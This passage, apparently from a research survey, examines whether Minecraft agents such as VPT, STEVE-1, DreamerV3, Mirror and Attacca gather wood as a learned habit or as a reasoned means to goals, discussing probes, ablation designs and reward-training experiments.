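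The sets of weights for similar goals overlapped. Those for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, for example, shared many weights. Copying in the weights for two goals at once generally produced an agent that pursued both. The investigators concluded that the agent has goal-specific reflexes that can be strengthened or weakened, and that it probably does no long-term reasoning about goals. They found no general-purpose mechanism that they could set to any goal.

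This is probably the best available account of how an agent could gather wood for many purposes without representing any of them. A collection of reflexes, each triggered by what is in view and in the inventory, would be enough for the agent to complete the crafting steps in order. VPT's behavior with the four logs looks much the same.

The evidence has limits even for Craftax. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. A probe also cannot do much better than the scene description when the scene already reveals the answer. A harder test would use situations where two agents see the same thing but should act differently, which STEVE-1's instructions can create. If STEVE-1 is in front of a tree with an empty inventory, it should chop the tree if the goal is a wooden tower and walk past it if the goal is to swim.

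The weight overlaps aren't quite enough to answer the question about shared parts either. The Craftax agent already gathered wood for its tools before the extra training. Training it to make torches, which require wood and coal, could leave its wood-gathering weights unchanged, and the method identifies only weights that changed. Two goals could therefore rely on the same gathering weights without the method finding any overlap.

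### Removing a gathering component

Nobody appears to have removed a component that STEVE-1 or GROOT uses to gather wood and then measured how much gathering the agent loses under each of many instructions. That experiment would be the most direct test of whether the agent uses the same components to gather under different instructions. Joseph and colleagues removed heads from an agent that takes no instructions, and Jucys and colleagues removed smaller parts of the same kind of agent but tested the effect on a single recording. *CrafterDojo* (2025) provides counterparts of VPT and STEVE-1 for Crafter, a lighter game where such experiments should take less compute, but it contributes models and tools and does not test the effect of removing parts of an agent.

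The possible results would mean different things.

| What falls when the component is gone | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Wood under every instruction that normally yields wood, but not dirt or seeds | These instructions share a part specific to wood |
| Wood, dirt and seeds alike | They share a general attacking skill |
| Wood when the user asks for wood, but not when the user asks for a log tower | Separate parts gather wood for different goals |
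| Wood only under unrelated instructions or with no goal | The part produces default gathering |

None of these results would show that the agent represents wood as a means to a goal, because a part of the network could be involved in every goal that needs wood and still be only a reflex.

STEVE-1 rarely collects wood unless asked, so under most instructions there would be almost no gathering for the experiment to reduce. Researchers could turn guidance off, which should bring out more of the underlying habits, or measure how the probability of chopping changes on recorded frames near trees. Removing single heads had so little effect on VPT that they would have to remove several at once, or a direction like the difference between tree and field. They would also need to remove random components of the same size for comparison, since a large enough cut anywhere would reduce log counts.

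Processor time is less of an obstacle. Jucys and colleagues estimate that one VPT run takes about 15 minutes of it. At that rate, a hundred runs under each of STEVE-1's eleven short instructions would take about 275 processor-hours per component, and probably less, since those tasks last only 2.5 minutes.

Choosing what to remove may be the hardest part. One option is to use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, so that each nonzero number can represent one thing, ideally something as specific as "tree ahead". *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies them to robot policies that, like STEVE-1, act on images and an instruction. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that they will separate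 such a policy's features perfectly. A feature that looks like "tree" might also help the agent attack animals or find its way through a forest, and removing it would then lower the wood count for reasons unrelated to gathering.

Researchers could repeat the test for any component across the 140 agents in *MultiSTEVE-1s*. If removing the same head reduced gathering under the same instructions in most of them, the result would be hard to attribute to the quirks of one training run.

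## Later agents trained by reward, with and without human data

Every Minecraft agent described so far that reliably gathered wood had learned from human play, through either recorded keypresses or video. Their results don't establish whether reward would teach the same habit to an agent that never saw a person play. Later agents provide some evidence, because some learned from reward without human data and others combined human data with different rewards.

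### Diamonds from reward alone

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues released in 2023 and described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to collect diamonds without any human recordings. Scientific American reported that it was the first AI system to do so. As it plays, DreamerV3 trains a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. It then improves its policy by practicing on the model's predictions, so it can learn a lot from each hour in the game.

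Nearly all of its reward came from 12 milestones: a log, planks, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, iron ore, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The agent earned one point the first time it obtained each item in an episode, and nothing for getting more of it.

Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier. DreamerV3 crafts an item with a single action, while VPT has to move a cursor around the crafting grid. Blocks also break after fewer attack actions. This matters a great deal for wood, because VPT's random-start run failed to make the 60 attacks in a row that a log normally takes. If faster mining cut the number to five, a policy that attacked half the time would succeed in about one of every 32 attempts at a tree, which is often enough to learn from.

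Ryu and colleagues, who compared their Mirror system with DreamerV3, put DreamerV3's training at 1,400 hours of play. VPT's main reinforcement learning run used about 233,000 hours. After its first 140 hours, DreamerV3 made an iron pickaxe in 1.7% of episodes. DreamerV3 used a different learning method and played an easier game, so its success doesn't show which of these VPT's random-start run needed.

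DreamerV3 learned to gather wood and stone from reward, without human data. However, it was rewarded directly for collecting its first log and its first stone, so it did not first have to discover that wood is useful.

A wooden pickaxe takes three logs, counting the crafting table, but only the first log earns a point. Similarly, a stone pickaxe and a furnace together take eleven cobblestones, and only the first earns a point. The agent had no human players to copy, so it must have learned to collect the extra materials because it needed them to craft later items that earned points. This effect is harder to see in VPT, because its reward also gave credit for the extra logs and cobblestones.

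A stricter test would reward the agent only for obtaining a diamond. If it still learned to chop trees, it would have discovered the whole chain of steps itself, but an agent starting from scratch would probably never reach a diamond by chance.

### A picture of the next step instead of a reward

Mirror has no reward that specifies wood or anything else. Instead, its video model leads the agent toward things it would not find by acting randomly, as a hand-designed reward would.

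The action network tries to bring about the frames that the video model generates, and the game shows what actually happened. Training then minimizes

−log p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, oₜ₊₁),

where aₜ is the action the agent took and oₜ₊₁ is the frame that really followed. This is close to the penalty for VPT's inverse dynamics model, except that the data come from the agent's own play. The frame that the video model had planned does not appear in the formula. If the plan showed a trunk breaking and the agent turned left instead, the attempt is still a correct example of how to turn left.

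But an agent that only learned to explain its own actions might never discover a new one, so Ryu and colleagues added random noise to its choices. If the agent reaches a tree and does not know how to break the trunk, the video model keeps generating the same next step until the noise happens to produce the right action. The agent then trains on that example and can repeat the action. Minecraft shows cracks spreading across a block as a player attacks it, so the video plan can presumably guide the agent after each attack, long before the block breaks.

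After 140 hours of practice, Mirror succeeded at making an iron pickaxe 15.6% of the time, about nine times DreamerV3's rate at the same point. Mirror did this without faster mining or simplified crafting. Its episodes were longer and continued after a death, which helped, but Ryu and colleagues report that it kept a large lead under DreamerV3's rules. However, Mirror's video model had trained on thousands of hours of people taking the steps that DreamerV3 had to find by itself.

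Mirror is also an unusually clear case of a reused skill. Its action network receives only the frames so far and the planned ones, not the goal, so if two goals lead the video model to generate the same frames of a breaking trunk, the network responds the same way to both. The video model and its text prompt determine whether the agent chops at all. In the pickaxe runs, a hand-written rule chose the prompt based on the player's inventory and health and whether a crafting screen was open. People therefore supplied the order of gathering through both the recordings and the rule.

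In a shorter test, Ryu and colleagues dropped the rule and gave the video model one text prompt for a task of about 30 seconds. In the woodland where Mirror chopped a tree every time on request, it also swam in 80% of attempts, climbed a hill in 90% and dug into the ground in 90% when prompted to do so. An agent that always went for the nearest tree would have done much worse on these tasks. Mirror could still have hit a few trees along the way, since the test scored only whether it did the task.

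Ryu and colleagues also applied guidance to the video model, which then followed its task significantly better. Like STEVE-1, this model was trained on a great deal of human play and needed guidance to prioritize the instruction over what people usually do.

In another run, Ryu and colleagues replaced the video model with VPT's early-game agent after reward training. That agent played ahead in a copy of the game, and Mirror's action network tried to reproduce the frames without seeing the keypresses. The action network reached diamonds after about 80 hours. It can therefore learn considerably more than it did in the main run, and they conclude that the video model is now the bottleneck.

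### One reward for many instructions

Reward training with a single goal made VPT search for trees almost regardless of the situation. Reward might have the opposite effect if an agent had to follow many different instructions. In *KPHarness*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in roughly this way.

The agent began as an 8-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text. It was first trained to imitate about 765,000 recorded stretches of Minecraft play, then trained with reinforcement learning on 32 tasks that covered moving around, interacting with the world and using menus. It received a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, with no reward for logs or any other intermediate step.

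The learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same task. Here the agent made eight. If attempt i earned reward Rᵢ, training strengthens or weakens its actions in proportion to

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the task. This training can make a behavior more reliable only if the agent already manages it occasionally, and in this case that ability came from imitation.

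A reward for completion should also discourage default gathering. An agent that stops to chop trees when told to kill a sheep is more likely to run out of time, so its detours would tend to end up in the failed attempts. Chen and colleagues found that the agent completed more tasks as training went on and took fewer turns overall. Fewer detours could explain both changes, but so could better aim. Counting the logs the agent collects under unrelated instructions, before and after the reward training, could help distinguish the two explanations.

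Acting alone, the trained policy solved 39 of 149 test tasks: 20 of 50 mining tasks, 18 of 49 combat tasks, but only one of 50 crafting tasks. Each attempt lasted at most 400 actions, or 20 seconds. Even experienced players take 50 seconds to make a crafting table from nothing, so most of the crafting tasks must have come with the materials. The agent's failures at crafting are therefore poor evidence about whether it would gather the materials it needs.

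Much of the agent's trouble seems to come from getting stuck. When Chen and colleagues made it always take its most likely action, it solved 23 tasks instead of 39, and its mining successes fell from 20 to 8. Some randomness probably helps it escape useless loops. Without changing the network, they then built a program around it that detects stalled attempts, tests possible causes and overrides some of the agent's actions. With this help the agent solved 70 tasks, including some on which the program had practiced. On 60 new tasks, the program raised the number solved from 8 to 15.

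*HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also used imitation followed by reinforcement learning, with a more detailed reward. The agent earns credit for completing a task and for verified progress toward it, and loses credit for failures and for the effort its attempt takes, so detours directly lower its reward. Like VPT, HiSTEVE kept a KL penalty, which Chen and colleagues did not use. HiSTEVE can make an iron pickaxe from scratch, but a separate vision-language model, not the policy trained with the reward, chooses each subtask, such as when to collect wood.

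Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes a different way to avoid a reward for particular items. The company trains a policy to reach goals that it is first given during use. Its model, Pan, takes images as goals. On Hacker News, Alex, one of Pantograph's founders, contrasted this approach with Dreamer, which needs a hand-written reward for every task.

According to Ryu and colleagues, the version called Pan-4B used goal-conditioned reinforcement learning on 500,000 hours of internet video, followed by 2,000 hours of recordings with human keypresses. That is about seven times as much video as VPT's foundation model had. Although the method was reinforcement learning, human play supplied the data in both stages.

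Pan would suit a test of whether an agent gathers prerequisites, because its reward doesn't have to include wood. One could give it a picture of a wooden wall and an empty inventory, then compare how many logs it collects with how many it collects for a dirt wall. The picture of the wooden wall could attract it to trees just because they look similar, so it would also be worth trying a furnace, which looks nothing like a tree but still requires a wooden pickaxe.

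### Paying VPT to explore and stay alive

If reward made VPT's diamond-seeking agent so persistent about trees, a different reward might undo the habit. Another group of researchers tried to retrain that agent to survive and explore. They gave it these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step alive | 0.0002 |
| Entering a new 4-by-4 patch of land | 2 |
| Entering a new type of landscape | 100 |
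| Taking damage | −2 per point of damage |
| Dying | −300 |

Surviving for ten minutes earned the agent only 2.4 points, barely more than reaching one new patch of land. In practice, it gained points mostly by exploring and lost them by getting hurt. It earned nothing for collecting logs, and chopping took time it could have spent reaching new land, although wood can help a player make weapons or a shelter.

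The researchers report that the agent learned to explore new areas, avoid monsters and other dangers, and change its behavior at night. There are no log counts for it, so it is unclear how much wood it still gathers. Even if it still chopped trees, the cause could be the KL term, which the researchers used to preserve the previous policy's skills, including breaking trees. The clearest evidence would come from retraining the agent with and without the KL term and comparing the log counts with those from before retraining.

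The same researchers tried to teach VPT to make an iron sword in five phases, each with rewards for different materials. The agent either kept to its old behavior or started wandering at random. They suggest that VPT had acquired an internal objective that overrode the new reward. A simpler explanation is that the training was too short. By their description, each phase ran for 10,000 game steps in ten parallel games, or less than an hour and a half of play. VPT's original reward training used more than 100,000 times as much play.

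The penalties could also have caused problems. The agent lost 0.1 points at every step and 50 points for dying, so 25 seconds of unproductive play lost it as many points as dying. If an episode ended when the agent died, an agent that could not find the materials would have had little incentive to stay alive.

Another experiment tested whether an agent would learn to survive because survival helps it collect things. The researchers again started from the diamond-seeking agent. They gave it one point for common items such as wood, dirt and cobblestone, five for coal, iron ore and planks, and 25 for rarer materials. They gave no reward for eating, building shelter or avoiding damage.

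The agent collected materials well, but it kept dying from hunger or at night. Staying alive is a standard example of an instrumental subgoal, since a dead player can't collect anything, yet the agent didn't learn to do it. It kept gathering, which VPT had already taught it and the new reward directly reinforced. This fits the idea that an agent can have a habit that looks instrumental without a general ability to work out what its goals require. The researchers make the stronger claim that some such behaviors are effectively unlearnable through standard reinforcement learning alone. Their experiments are too small to establish that, and OpenAI's early reward runs would have looked just as hopeless without the right starting policy.

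### Interacting with the wrong things

None of these reward experiments measured how often an agent chops trees when it should be doing something else. *Attacca* (Seo and Yoon, 2026) came closer by testing whether a policy trained by imitation could find and use a particular target while ignoring other objects around it.

Attacca receives a picture with the target marked, such as a block of diamond ore, and an instruction to mine, hunt or place blocks. The picture comes from a different world, so the agent cannot find its target by matching the scenery. Seo and Yoon trained it on recordings of experienced players who searched for a target, walked up to it and interacted with it. The network had to copy the players' actions and also predict where the target was on the screen and whether the player was searching, approaching or interacting.

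In each test, the target was out of view at the start. Seo and Yoon counted an attempt as a clean success only if the agent reached the goal without interacting with any object of the wrong kind. They also measured the share of an agent's interactions that involved the right kind of object. The comparison includes ROCKET-2, an earlier policy from some of the same researchers as GROOT. ROCKET-2 also takes a picture with a marked target as input. Seo and Yoon retrained all the older policies in the table on Attacca's recordings.

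| Policy | Mining: clean success | Mining: right object | Hunting: clean success | Hunting: right object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1, text | 0.5% | 9% | 5.5% | 18% |
| STEVE-1, video | 2% | 21% | 4% | 16% |
| GROOT | 1% | 12% | 4% | 13% |
| ROCKET-2 | 23.5% | 74% | 18.5% | 56% |
| Attacca | 39% | 78% | 47.5% | 73% |

When the agents were given a text goal for mining, more than 90% of STEVE-1's interactions were with the wrong kind of object, compared with 20% to 30% of Attacca's. STEVE-1 had performed much better in its original tests, but the targets there were mostly easy to find, such as dirt, and touching something else did not count as a failure.

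Default gathering does not explain all of these errors. An agent might hit a tree because it usually chops trees, because it mistook the tree for its target, or because its aim was off. Distinguishing these causes would require knowing which wrong objects the agent chose. If it hit logs equally often when looking for a cow, coal or a diamond, habit would be the likely cause.

Seo and Yoon tested ROCKET-2 with three kinds of goal picture. It succeeded 75% of the time when the picture was taken close to the target in the same world, but only 24% when it was taken from farther away in that world and 30% when it came from a different world. In one run, ROCKET-2 approached the diamond ore, then backed away until its view matched the distant picture. Seo and Yoon conclude that it was trying to reproduce the view instead of reaching the target. Attacca succeeded in 81% to 89% of attempts with all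 three kinds of picture.

Like STEVE-1, ROCKET-2 had originally learned from goals taken from the same recording as the actions. This gives some support to the suggestion that STEVE-1 gathered logs for its tower because the goal clip showed logs, though the two policies use quite different kinds of goals.

Reinforcement learning can also improve policies like ROCKET-2. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained one this way across many goals and reported about four times as many successful interactions. Their result concerns how reliably an agent reaches a target someone has chosen for it.

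Attacca also depends on someone choosing its targets. In one long test, it had to mine an oak log, then diamond ore, and then use a crafting table to make a diamond pickaxe. It finished in 27 of 50 attempts, compared with four for the retrained ROCKET-2. But Seo and Yoon supplied the three goals in order, much as Lifshitz and colleagues had done with prompt chaining, and a script operated the crafting screen. Mining diamond ore also requires an iron pickaxe, which was not among the goals, so the agent must have started with one. Attacca can look for an oak tree and then move on to the next target, but the test did not require it to work out what the wood was for.

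Agents that make their own plans now do this well. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general-purpose agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Nobody gave the agents a list of materials or told them to start with wood. They wrote programs to control their players instead of using a mouse and keyboard. They had stone tools six minutes after running their first program and iron tools after 14, and they killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.
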